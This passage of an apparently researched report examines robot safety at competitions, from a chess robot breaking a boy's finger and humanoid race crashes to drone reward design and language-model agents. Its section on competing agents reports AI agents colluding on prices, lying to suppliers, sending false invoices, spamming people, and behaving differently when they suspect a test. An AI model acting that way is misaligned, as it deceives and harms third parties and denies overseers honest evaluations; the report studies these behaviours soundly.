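where g is the acceleration of gravity and μ measures the friction between finger and piece. For a 50-gram piece and μ = 0.3, that is about 0.8 newtons. Even with ten times that force, for a secure grip, the gripper would press less hard than the weight of a litre of water, which is very unlikely to break a finger.

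A trapped finger can't move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 distinguishes between clamping a body part and pushing it, and limits both force and pressure. The pressure limits matter most for hard edges, which concentrate force on a small area. A gripper near people also needs a quick release, because some grippers stay closed when they lose power and an emergency stop could leave the finger trapped.

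Officials mostly blamed the boy. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the boy had apparently violated the safety rules and called the robot "absolutely safe". Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had hurried, but Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger* also quotes him as saying that the operators would have to consider better protection. According to ACS's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent*, he said the children had heard the rule to wait for the robot to finish.

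Universal Robots calls it "entirely unreasonable" to blame the child, because anyone could have foreseen that a player would be concentrating on the game. Robophilosophy's *Chess Robot Breaks Finger of Young Opponent at the Moscow Open* agrees that the robot, not the human, should have to follow the safety rules. In *Why did this chess-playing robot break a child’s finger?*, Smith (2022) interviewed the AI professor Toby Walsh, who blames the people who built the robot and switched it on.

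The specialists have the better argument, and Smagin unintentionally supports it. The Moscow Times (2022) quotes him as saying that the boy probably broke the rules "in time trouble", meaning short of time on the clock. The game penalises waiting, so a safeguard that depends on a seven-year-old's patience is likely to fail.

Smagin also said this was the robot's first incident in 15 years. However, McGourty recounts a near miss in 2010. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik mistook a pause for the end of the robot's move, much as the boy had, and offered his hand for a draw. He had to snatch it away when the arm moved again.

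The public evidence consists of a short video and officials' statements to the press, with no log or engineer's inspection. ChessTech's *Robot squeezes finger* (2022) says that reports of a fracture were false, although Lazarev confirmed the break. AI Incident Database's *Incident 241*, which is based on five news reports, gives the date as 21 July, two days later than the press. These small discrepancies show how little anyone recorded about an injury that was reported worldwide.

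### Humanoid runners

In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Bloomberg's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that most of the 21 robots had operators running beside them with joysticks, and some operators also held their robots on leashes. One large robot with fans on its arms lost control and hit the barricade between the robots and the human runners.

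The barricade protected the runners but not the handlers. Smithsonian magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half-Marathon* reports that at least one robot took its operator down with it when it fell. VnExpress' *70% of humanoids fail to finish world’s first humanoid half-marathon* describes a robot called Shennong spinning in circles, hitting a wall and pulling down its handlers. These may be accounts of the same crash. A leash can help a handler hold up a light robot, but a heavy robot can pull the handler down by the leash when it falls.

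That August, an H1 robot made by the Chinese company Unitree knocked a man over during the 1,500 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. Newsflare's *Crowd shocked as robot runner knocks over human at race in China* identifies him as an event technician. The Asia Business Daily's *Charging Ahead Despite a Person in Front* says that the robot had veered off the track and that the man was not seriously hurt.

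Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told Qiao (2025), in *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*, that the company controlled the robot remotely to get the best performance from it. In Newsflare's second account, the operator followed closely behind. The robot may have blocked the operator's view of the technician, which would make running behind it a poor way to supervise it.

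The Asia Business Daily argues, plausibly, that the robot lacked collision avoidance, but it infers this from the crash. It also bases its warning on a 100 kg robot, while the H1 weighs about 47 kg. At the H1's average speed of 3.8 m/s, its kinetic energy would be about 340 joules, roughly half that of a 100 kg robot. That is still more than enough to knock someone over, and the fall may do more harm than the impact.

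The organisers of the 2026 half-marathon moved the operators away from the robots. The Chinese broadcaster CRI (2026) reports that remote operators had to stay in vehicles unless leaving them was absolutely necessary. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) also announced that barriers or planted strips would separate the robots from the runners.

The scoring also encouraged autonomy. According to UNB (2026), a Bangladeshi news agency, officials multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. A remotely controlled robot crossed the line first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but its adjusted time was about 57 minutes 59 seconds, so an autonomous robot that finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds won. Science and Technology Daily's *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (2025) describes a similar rule at the 2025 Games that multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8.

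These rules take operators away from the machines, but they also reward a team for removing the person who might notice someone in the way. The scoring would do more for safety if teams first had to show that their robot could stop for a dummy on the course.

The robots had also become much faster. The 2026 winner averaged 7 m/s (25 km/h), compared with 2.2 m/s for the winner a year earlier. For robots of equal mass, the higher speed gives about ten times the kinetic energy.

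A running robot can't brake like a car, because its feet would stop while its body pitched forward. To slow down without tipping, it has to put its feet ahead of its centre of mass. If the centre of mass is at height h and a horizontal distance x behind the foot, the deceleration it can sustain is roughly

a = g·x / h

If h is 0.9 metres and x is 0.3 metres, that gives a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², less than half of what Formula Student requires from a car's emergency brake. From 7 m/s, the robot would need about 7.5 metres to stop, plus 3.5 metres for each half-second of delay before braking.

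Several robots collided with objects in 2026. Belt and Road Portal (2026), a Chinese government site, reports that a robot made by the electronics company Honor could not stop in time and ran into the safety barrier. Associated Press' *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) has photographs of one robot crashing into a board beyond the finish line and of security staff helping to carry another robot away on a stretcher. Open Magazine's *Robots Leave Humans in the Dust in Beijing Half-Marathon Shocker* (2026) reports that the winning robot hit a railing near the end and people helped it up.

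People who help a fallen robot up come within its reach just after it has failed. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (2026) reports 102 teams and 47 finishers, 18 of them autonomous. Staff and team members presumably had to collect more than 50 robots from the course, some of them damaged. Each robot still carried a battery, and its motors might have been live.

Two more incidents followed in August 2026. *Humanoid robot loses control during the race* (Williams, 2026) describes a robot on a test run in Beijing that picked up too much speed, hit a padded barrier and fell backwards as sparks flew from its waist. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) also reports the sparks but says the robot hit a wall. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, a weightlifting robot toppled into the judges' table, according to *It came for the gold, found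 the judges instead* (Open Magazine, 2026).

| Incident | Who was exposed | How people controlled the robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April 2025: robot pulls its handlers down | Handlers | Not stated; most robots had joysticks | Video and press |
| 1,500 metres, August 2025: robot knocks a man over | A technician | Remote control | Video, press and the maker's statement |
| Half-marathon, April 2026: robot hits the safety barrier | Spectators behind the barrier | Not stated | Press |
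| Test run, August 2026: robot crashes and throws sparks | Anyone recovering the robot | Not stated | Video and press |
| Weightlifting, August 2026: robot falls onto a table | Judges | Not stated | Video and press |

It is hard to learn from these cases without knowing whether a person was steering the robot. If so, the remedy might be a better view or a faster radio link, whereas an autonomous robot's sensors or control policy might be at fault. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) counts more than 2,000 robots at the event, so organisers could quickly build a useful record by publishing each robot's control mode and every contact with a person.

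### Why cutting the power makes a robot fall

A robot arm bolted to a table usually stops safely when it loses power. A humanoid constantly moves its joints to stay upright, so it falls if its motors stop. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade-press article in Machine Design, warns that the fall can be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the emergency stop button.

The danger is easy to estimate by treating the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of mass m and length L that tips over at its feet. Its centre of mass starts at a height of L/2, and the energy of its drop turns into rotation at an angular speed ω:

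mgL/2 = ½(mL²/3)ω²

The top of the rod moves at ωL, so the head hits the floor at

v = √(3gL)

For a robot 1.8 metres tall, that is 7.3 m/s (26 km/h). If it weighs 47 kg, the fall releases about 415 joules, more than the H1's kinetic energy while running. From a lean of 5 degrees, it would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, so someone standing beside it would have little time to step away.

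Real robots fold at the knees when their motors go slack, so they land closer to their feet and probably less violently. A robot whose joints lock would fall more like the rod. A robot that loses power while running at 7 m/s could also slide about 5 metres across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5.

A category 0 emergency stop cuts power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest before cutting power. For a humanoid, a category 1 stop would mean ceasing to walk, crouching or sitting down, and then switching off the motors. This resembles DARPA's sequence of a pause followed by a disable, and it has the same weakness, because crouching requires working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of those may be the reason for the stop.

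Officials therefore need both commands, and people need to stay far enough away that cutting the power is safe. For a standing robot, that distance is at least its height plus the reach of its arms, and for a runner it also includes how far the robot might slide. Laboratories often hang a humanoid from an overhead frame during tests so that a strap catches it if it falls. That would work for weightlifting and at the start line, but not along a 21 km course.

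Existing standards do not address much of this. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the main standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. A separate standard for personal-care robots does not apply in factories. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* also lists dynamic stability and contact with untrained people among the risks that current standards do not cover.

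ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill part of the gap. The draft, still under committee review, sets safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that keep themselves upright on legs or wheels. It covers only industrial sites, so even after publication it would not apply to a sports hall full of children.

According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, mobile robots in warehouses stay safe mainly by keeping their distance and stopping when someone comes too close. But a humanoid is useful because it touches things, so a rule against all contact would defeat its purpose.

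### Sports and shows that involve hitting

Robot boxing requires contact between the robots, and humans have operated most of the fighters. At a Chinese tournament in May 2025, people steered Unitree's smaller G1 robots mainly with handheld controllers, according to GMT8 Press' *The World’s First Humanoid Robot Combat Tournament Concludes*. Yicai Global's *China’s Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest* reported that the robots could usually stand up within five seconds of a fall.

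That ability helps in the match but endangers a referee who bends over a fallen robot. Damage isn't a reliable sign that a robot has stopped, either. Ubergizmo's *Damaged Humanoid Robot Continues Fighting in Viral Clip* (2026) describes a fighter that carried on with serious structural damage. However broken a robot looks, nobody should enter the ring until its motors are off.

Some organisers have also put a person in the ring. Williams reproduces an ABC News post about a humanoid sparring with a human boxer at the 2026 World Robot Conference. A boxer can't be kept at a safe distance from the robot, so its strength and speed have to be low enough for its hardest punch to be safe. The limits for robots that share workplaces with people would be a cautious starting point. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how German accident insurers helped develop those limits from research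 on what the human body can tolerate.

The worst injury caused by a humanoid robot among these reports happened at a show rather than a contest. A Unitree robot demonstrating martial arts at a museum in Hubei, China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The family later reached a settlement with the museum's operator.

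Two months earlier, Prada (2026) had reported another kick in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. Engineers said afterward that the robot was working "as intended". If so, the robot performed its routine correctly with a child in reach, and it lacked the same safeguard that the Moscow chess robot had needed.

Testing exposes staff in the same way. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a robot that can copy movements kicked and injured an engineer during a test. The OECD's monitor collects and classifies news reports automatically, so its entries are useful for finding incidents but add little independent evidence about their causes.

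### What fighting robots teach about handling

People steer nearly all fighting robots, but the contests offer plenty of experience in handling machines that can maim someone. The arena's walls and roof protect the crews during a fight. Crews are more exposed when they repair a robot, carry it into the arena, test its weapon or collect it afterwards.

Three safeguards protect people during most of that work. A weapon lock is a pin or bar that physically prevents the weapon from moving. A removable link is a plug that connects the battery to the motors, so pulling it out cuts their power. A radio failsafe sets the drive and weapon to zero if the receiver loses its signal. Inspectors can test the failsafe by switching off the transmitter while the robot is running in a test box, which is worthwhile because some receivers repeat the last command by default.

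The crew typically carries the robot in with the lock on and the link out, connects the link, removes the lock and leaves. Afterwards, the lock goes back on before anyone works near the weapon. The crew removes the lock last because a faulty controller could otherwise start the weapon as soon as the link is connected, while someone's hand is still inside the robot.

Cutting the power doesn't stop a weapon that is already spinning. For a uniform disc of mass m whose edge moves at speed v, the stored energy is

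E = ¼mv²

A 10 kg disc with an edge speed of 400 km/h (111 m/s) holds about 31,000 joules. If friction removed 300 watts on average, the disc would take more than 100 seconds to stop. Common rules therefore require spinning weapons to stop within a minute of losing power. To meet that limit, this disc would have to lose about 515 watts on average, so a brake would need to remove about 215 watts in addition to friction.

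Even so, builders describe cut hands and battery burns from the pits. These accounts are mostly anecdotes, without a count of injuries or of hours spent handling the robots. They help identify the dangerous jobs but aren't enough to measure how much a lock or link reduces the risk.

Humanoid contests could adopt the removable link almost unchanged. Once a handler has pulled out the link and pocketed it, nobody can restart the robot by radio while others lift it onto a stretcher. The robot has to be lying down or hanging from a strap first, because a standing humanoid would fall on the handler when the link was pulled.

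## Does the aim of winning make AI agents take more risks?

The Urban Challenge logs could not show whether competition made the robot cars take more risks, because nobody ran the same cars without a race. Small drones are cheap to crash, and researchers can change the reward a drone's software gets for winning. Two recent experiments did so, with different results. In one, a drone flew faster and more aggressively against a live rival than after the rival had crashed. In the other, the researchers reported that their drones kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. How often drones crash depends heavily on the penalty for crashing and on which rivals they trained against.

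### Drones that learned to race by racing

Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward and adjusts its policy to raise that score. The usual reward in drone racing gives a drone points for every bit of progress towards the next gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, dropped those points and trained two 32-gram drones against each other in simulation, mostly rewarding results:

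| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while in the lead | +10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | +5 |
| Completing a lap first | +50 |
| A crash that ends the drone's race | −2 |
| Each time step in contact with something | −0.1 |

The drones also lost points for turning sharply, which discouraged them from wasting energy. They learned to fly fast, overtake and block, although the reward didn't include terms for any of these.

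On a track with six gates, one drone reached 9.9 m/s against a live rival but only 8.7 m/s once the rival had crashed. It went through the final gate at 8.3 m/s in the first case and 5.4 m/s in the second, so it had about 2.4 times as much kinetic energy there when the rival was still racing. The policy and the track were the same, so this comparison comes close to answering the question directly. With the rival out, the drone could collect all the remaining points just by staying in the air. Pasumarti and colleagues give no range across races, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

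In one real race, blocking caused a collision. The drone that was slightly ahead flew wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival outwards into the gate's frame. The reward included no penalty for this. A drone even gains reward by putting its rival out of the race, because it then passes every remaining gate in the lead.

But training to win also had a safety benefit. On real hardware, drones that had trained against a rival crashed less often than drones that had trained alone for speed, although neither kind crashed in the matching simulations. When the researchers added obstacles to the simulated tracks, the speed-trained drones completed no laps, because their reward penalized moving away from the next gate, even briefly to get round an obstacle. A badly chosen reward can therefore cause crashes even when no rival is present.

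Each pair of policies raced only three times with real drones. On the harder track, the drone trained to win beat the speed-trained one twice, and the third race was a draw because they collided. It also drew all three races against a policy that Pasumarti and colleagues had trained with points for both progress and overtaking, which was the weakest of the four they tested. The stronger drone crashed twice while it had a clear lead, and once at the start as both drones rushed for the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues think the rival's erratic flying was unlike anything their drone had met in training, which would mean that a weak opponent can be more dangerous than a skilled one.

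### What a crash costs the drone

A penalty of 2 points looks trivial next to a bonus of 50, but a crash also ends the drone's race, so it loses every point it would have earned later. Drones pass a gate six times a lap on both tracks. A drone that leads throughout a lap earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points, while one that stays behind earns 6 × 5 = 30. If they crash at the start of the last lap, the costs are:

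- Leading drone: 110 + 2 = 112 points
- Trailing drone: 30 + 2 = 32 points

The trailing drone has much less to lose, and it can gain 80 points by getting past. Suppose that it has one chance to overtake, at the start of the last lap. The attempt either puts it in the lead, with probability s, or ends in a crash. Trying is better than following if

110s − 2(1 − s) > 30, so s > 32/112 ≈ 0.29

Under this reward, the attempt is worth making even with a 71 per cent chance of crashing. In practice, holding back doesn't always mean losing, since the drone may get another opportunity or the leader may crash on its own. A learned policy also only approximates the best response to its reward. Still, this reward does little to discourage a losing drone from taking risks.

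Raising the penalty would help, but it would take a very large increase. For the drone to refuse any attempt with more than a 10 per cent chance of crashing, the penalty P would have to satisfy

0.9 × 110 − 0.1P = 30, so P = 690

That is 345 times the actual penalty. Early in training, when most flights end in a crash, such a large penalty could teach the drone to hover safely instead of racing.

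The penalty for contact is also weak. At 50 decisions a second, an agent loses half a point for a bump lasting a tenth of a second, but earns an extra 5 points for reaching the next gate in the lead instead of behind. In a car race with the same reward, an agent would gain by bumping a rival to get past, as long as both cars could continue.

### Racing against a champion

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced up to four 220-gram drones at once, at speeds of up to 22 m/s. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. In some races, five-time Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper flew one of the drones.

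The researchers trained their drone policies in three ways. Some policies learned alone, with no information about other drones, and others learned in groups of four. The third method, called league play, trained a drone mainly against earlier versions of itself. In a quarter of cases, its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four of which had trained alone and took no account of other drones.

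In simulated races of up to eight drones, the solo-trained policies crashed 78 per cent of the time on average when racing against copies of themselves. League play cut that to 23 per cent and barely slowed the drones. In a separate set of four-drone races, the average lap took 4.96 seconds with league play, compared with 4.93 for the solo-trained policies.

The solo-trained drones could not detect their rivals, so they were not taking calculated risks. When four copies raced, they all flew the same fast line and had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that drones need to train with others, but weak evidence about how the aim of winning affects a drone that can detect its rivals.

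Training with the same partners every time did not prepare the drones well for unfamiliar opponents. Policies that had learned in groups of four avoided their own training partners almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the course on average. Racing teams face a similar problem if they test only with their own cars and first meet a rival's software on race day. League play coped better with unfamiliar opponents, but its average completion fell to 56 per cent with eight drones in the air, twice as many as in training.

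Geles and colleagues then flew the league-trained policy in a real arena:

| Race | Pilot | Starts | Average share of course completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | AI | 13 | 100% |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% |
| One AI drone against Schaepper | AI | 5 | 100% |
| One AI drone against Schaepper | Schaepper | 5 | 53% |
| Three AI drones against Schaepper | AI | 12 | 92% |
| Three AI drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58% |
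| Four AI drones | AI | 12 | 91% |

Geles and colleagues conclude that competitive pressure made the human pilot, Schaepper, fly more riskily but had no such effect on the AI. Schaepper's own account supports the conclusion about him, since he said that falling behind early often forces a pilot onto riskier lines to catch up. He was usually behind, partly because his starts were slower. In solo runs, his best first lap took 1.1 seconds longer than the AI's.

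Schaepper may also have crashed for other reasons. Forty-two cameras gave the AI the position and speed of every drone, while he had to rely on the view from his own drone's camera. He reported that it was hard to anticipate what the drones would do when several flew close together.

The AI's 100 per cent finishing rate is weak evidence because it comes from only five duels. A policy that crashed in 45 per cent of duels would still have a 5 per cent chance of finishing five in a row. The AI also finished ahead of Schaepper in all five, so the duels show little about how it flies when it is losing. The races between AI drones are more informative because at least one drone must be behind, but only three of them had a full field of four.

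### A drone with little reason to gamble

The reward may explain much of the AI's steadiness. Geles and colleagues gave their drone 1 point for each metre of progress towards the next gate and only a small bonus for its place in the race. With four drones, the leader received 0.01 points per time step and the last drone 0.0025.

Training also discounted future points by 1.5 per cent per step, with 50 steps a second. A point due in one second therefore counted as 0.47 of a point, and one due in five seconds as 0.02. At 15 m/s, a drone makes 0.3 metres of progress per step, so the value of its future is about:

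- Progress: 0.3 ÷ 0.015 = 20 points
- Being first instead of last: 0.0075 ÷ 0.015 = 0.5 points

Hitting another drone at that speed took off a further 1.15 points, so a drone that crashed lost about 21 points in all. Ignoring any speed it gains by overtaking, the drone should accept no more than about a 2.4 per cent chance of crashing in exchange for a guaranteed move from last place to first. The equivalent figure for Pasumarti's trailing drone was 71 per cent.

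These calculations are rough, and the one for Pasumarti's drone doesn't discount later points. But the gap is so large that the two experiments probably don't conflict. Geles and colleagues mostly rewarded fast flying, and their drone kept its distance whether it was ahead or behind. The drone that Pasumarti and colleagues rewarded mostly for beating its rival flew harder when it had a rival to beat. A drone that gained as much from first place as a professional pilot does might race more like Schaepper.

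Geles and colleagues also deducted points for getting too close, which can discourage danger before anything breaks. The deduction began when another drone came within 20 centimetres, twice the distance they counted as a collision. For a drone flying at 20 m/s, which earned 0.4 points per step for progress, the deductions were:

| Distance to nearest drone | Points lost per step |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.001 |
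| 15 cm | 0.04 |
| 10 cm | 1.2 |

When the researchers gave this deduction more weight, the drones flew more slowly but completed more of the course. At the weight they chose, lap times stayed competitive and the drones completed over 89 per cent of the course in simulated four-drone races. That compromise is reasonable for a hand-sized drone but would be unacceptable for a 690 kg car.

### When a riskier policy pays

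The same reasoning applies to a team choosing how its car should drive. Let W be what a win is worth to the team, C the cost of a crash, p the chance of winning and c the chance of crashing. On average, a race is worth

pW − cC

A riskier policy adds Δw to the chance of winning and Δc to the chance of crashing. It pays when ΔwW is greater than ΔcC, or

C < W × Δw/Δc

The value of Δw already accounts for races that the riskier policy loses by crashing. If that policy crashes so often that it wins fewer races than the safer one, Δw is negative and the added risk is never worthwhile.

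Suppose that two equal teams race for a prize of $1 million. With careful settings, each wins half the time and has a 5 per cent chance of crashing. One team then switches to faster settings, which raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent and its chance of crashing to 15 per cent. Here Δw and Δc are both 0.1, so the switch pays if a crash costs less than $1 million. If a crash costs $300,000, the average results are:

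- **Both careful:** $485,000 each
- **One faster:** $555,000 for the faster team and $385,000 for the other
- **Both faster:** $455,000 each

Each team does better by switching, whatever the other does. Once both have switched, each wins half the time, as before, but crashes three times as often and is $30,000 worse off. There is only one prize, so extra risk can change who wins it but not the total they win. This calculation counts injuries only if the team has to pay for them.

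Organisers could change the result without spending more on prizes by giving $600,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the runner-up. Winning would then be worth only $200,000 more than losing. The switch would be worthwhile only if a crash cost less than $200,000, so a team facing a $300,000 repair bill would keep the careful settings. Withholding the runner-up's share from a team whose car crashed would discourage risk further.

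Simulated drone races show the same effect of scoring. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 four-drone races between policies trained in different ways. The solo-trained policies crashed most but took the most first places, because they were very fast when nothing got in their way. Geles and colleagues note that these policies may be the better choice if only first place counts. Any scoring that rewards regular finishes favours policies trained through league play. The robot air hockey organisers went further and ranked programs by safety before skill.

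A competitor's best choice can also change during a race. On the last lap, a car that is well behind has almost no chance of winning if it drives carefully, so nearly any gamble improves its chances. It also has few future points to lose. The leader is likely to win by driving carefully and has more to lose by gambling. Race control should therefore watch trailing cars especially closely near the end, and it could ban overtaking in the most dangerous corners on the last lap.

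### Language models that compete for customers

A drone's reward shapes its policy during training, but a language-model agent usually receives its aim as a written instruction. Such an agent is built on a general-purpose language model, plans in words or code, and calls tools. Competition between these agents has mostly been over sales, where they risked other people's money and trust.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closest to the drone experiments because they trained their models to win. Two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people, who picked the message they preferred, and training reinforced the winner. A further model then checked new messages for problems. These are the shares it flagged before and after a version of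 the training that also used the audience's comments:

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False campaign claims | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

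Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou present the changes as relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's posts. Most of the changes are less than two percentage points, and Llama's posts became more accurate.

It is also unclear how much the false claims helped. With a simpler training method, Qwen made 57 per cent more false product claims but barely improved its results against the untrained model. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, so the experiment mainly tested what happens when a model learns to please an audience, and a seller with no competitors could learn the same habits from its customers.

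### The vending machine contests

Larger and newer models have competed in a business simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores them separately.

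Some AI agents fixed prices when they competed in simulated vending businesses. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The competition hadn't changed much between the two, so the difference probably came from the models.

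The newer models were dishonest in other ways, even without a rival. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four newest Arena games, also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. But dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in solo runs and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

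Agents given a single aim can do harm outside a simulation too. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents were each given $300 and a computer and told to "make as much money as possible". One agent, running Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The experimenters cancelled the invoices, but the strangers had already received them. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. None of the seven earned any revenue, and several were inactive for most of their 72 hours.

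Competition can also favour the agent that does least. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had models compete for profit with real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
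| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra finished first without selling anything, mainly because it spent so little. In the risk formula, spending more had a negative Δw over such a short period. A race in which most cars crash would also reward caution. DARPA's 2005 desert race did so to some extent, since only five of 23 vehicles finished. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra spent little because of the ranking or would have been just as cautious alone.

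All these results come from tests, and some models now behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending machine simulation and recalled a paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed only small orders and came twelfth. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports a separate test in which the same model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the instructions included a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

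That was a quick study, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if the effect is real, an agent that acts carefully in practice may not do so in the final. Organisers could make practice and competition look as similar as possible, though an agent might still tell them apart by the date or the prize.

### From false prices to physical risk

The vending simulation results are poor evidence of how often a language model would choose a dangerous manoeuvre. Agents that lied about soft drink prices often suffered no penalty, whereas a crash usually ends a racing car's chance of winning. An agent that aims only to win therefore has a reason to avoid crashing, even when it has no reason to be honest.

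The incentive to avoid a collision is weaker if the other party comes off worse. Suppose that a 47 kg humanoid running at 3.8 m/s hits a 20 kg child who is standing still, and that they move on together. Their shared speed is

47 × 3.8 ÷ (47 + 20) ≈ 2.7 m/s

The robot slows by only 1.1 m/s, while the child's speed changes by 2.7 m/s in an instant. The robot might well stay on its feet and win. Unless its score includes a heavy penalty for touching a person, it loses little more than time by hurting the child. The same is true when a heavy vehicle pushes a light one off the course, or when Pasumarti's drone forces its rival into a gate.

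Dishonesty could become a physical danger once machines rely on each other's messages. Fletcher and colleagues suggested that robot cars transmit their intentions, which would help if the messages were accurate. But GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. A racing agent that behaved similarly might announce that it would hold its line, then move across as its rival came alongside. No experiment described here tested that. As a precaution, a car should use a rival's message only to leave more room than its own sensors call for, never less.

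## What goes wrong when language models operate robots?

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to move a robot. Since 2025, researchers have connected models to robot dogs, robot arms and simulated humanoids. Most of these tests had no rival or prize, so they show which mistakes models make even when speed isn't rewarded.

### From an instruction to a motor

An order passes through four stages on its way to the motors:

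1. A person gives an instruction, such as "fetch the ball".
2. The language model turns it into a plan, a command or a program. It might write a line of code that sends the robot forward at 1 m/s for three seconds.
3. The robot's interface, which is the set of commands that outside programs may use, receives the order.
4. A low-level controller works out how each joint has to move, many times a second, and drives the motors.

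Google announced PaLM-E in March 2023. It could write commands such as "move the blue block to the left" but couldn't control a robot directly, according to Understanding AI. Google followed it with the first vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many robots now combine the two kinds of model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a task and leaves the movements to a VLA.

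The drone-racing policies in the previous section skip most of this chain. They turn position and speed into a few numbers for the rotors 50 times a second and can't issue any other commands. A bad policy can crash its drone, but it can't write a new program or operate a second machine. A language-model agent can do whatever its tools allow, including things nobody has tested.

The choice of tools makes a large difference to what a model can do. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, connected 12 models to robots in several ways, mostly in simulation:

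| What the model works through | What it sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in between | Forces on joints, or small movements of an arm's hand | Best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks with an arm |
| A program it writes | Code that reads sensors and sets the motors | Several models balanced a robot dog for nearly two seconds; none got a fallen humanoid to stand |
| A ready-made walking policy | Speed and direction | Simple navigation succeeded; mazes and memory tasks often failed |
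| A VLA | Approval or correction of the arm's next movement | Far better than direct control, but worse than the VLA alone on familiar tasks |

Letting a language model overrule a robot's other software helps only if the model can tell when that software is wrong. In the last result, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did worse on familiar tasks than two older Claude models because it overruled the robot's vision-language-action model (VLA) too often. It did best on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone.

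The Decoder reports a similar pattern in other research, where success rates fell sharply when models had to build robot functions from low-level steps instead of using ready-made ones. A model that can't balance a robot may therefore still walk one into somebody if it is given a walking policy. Safety tests need to give the model the same tools it would have on the real robot.

### Decisions that take seconds

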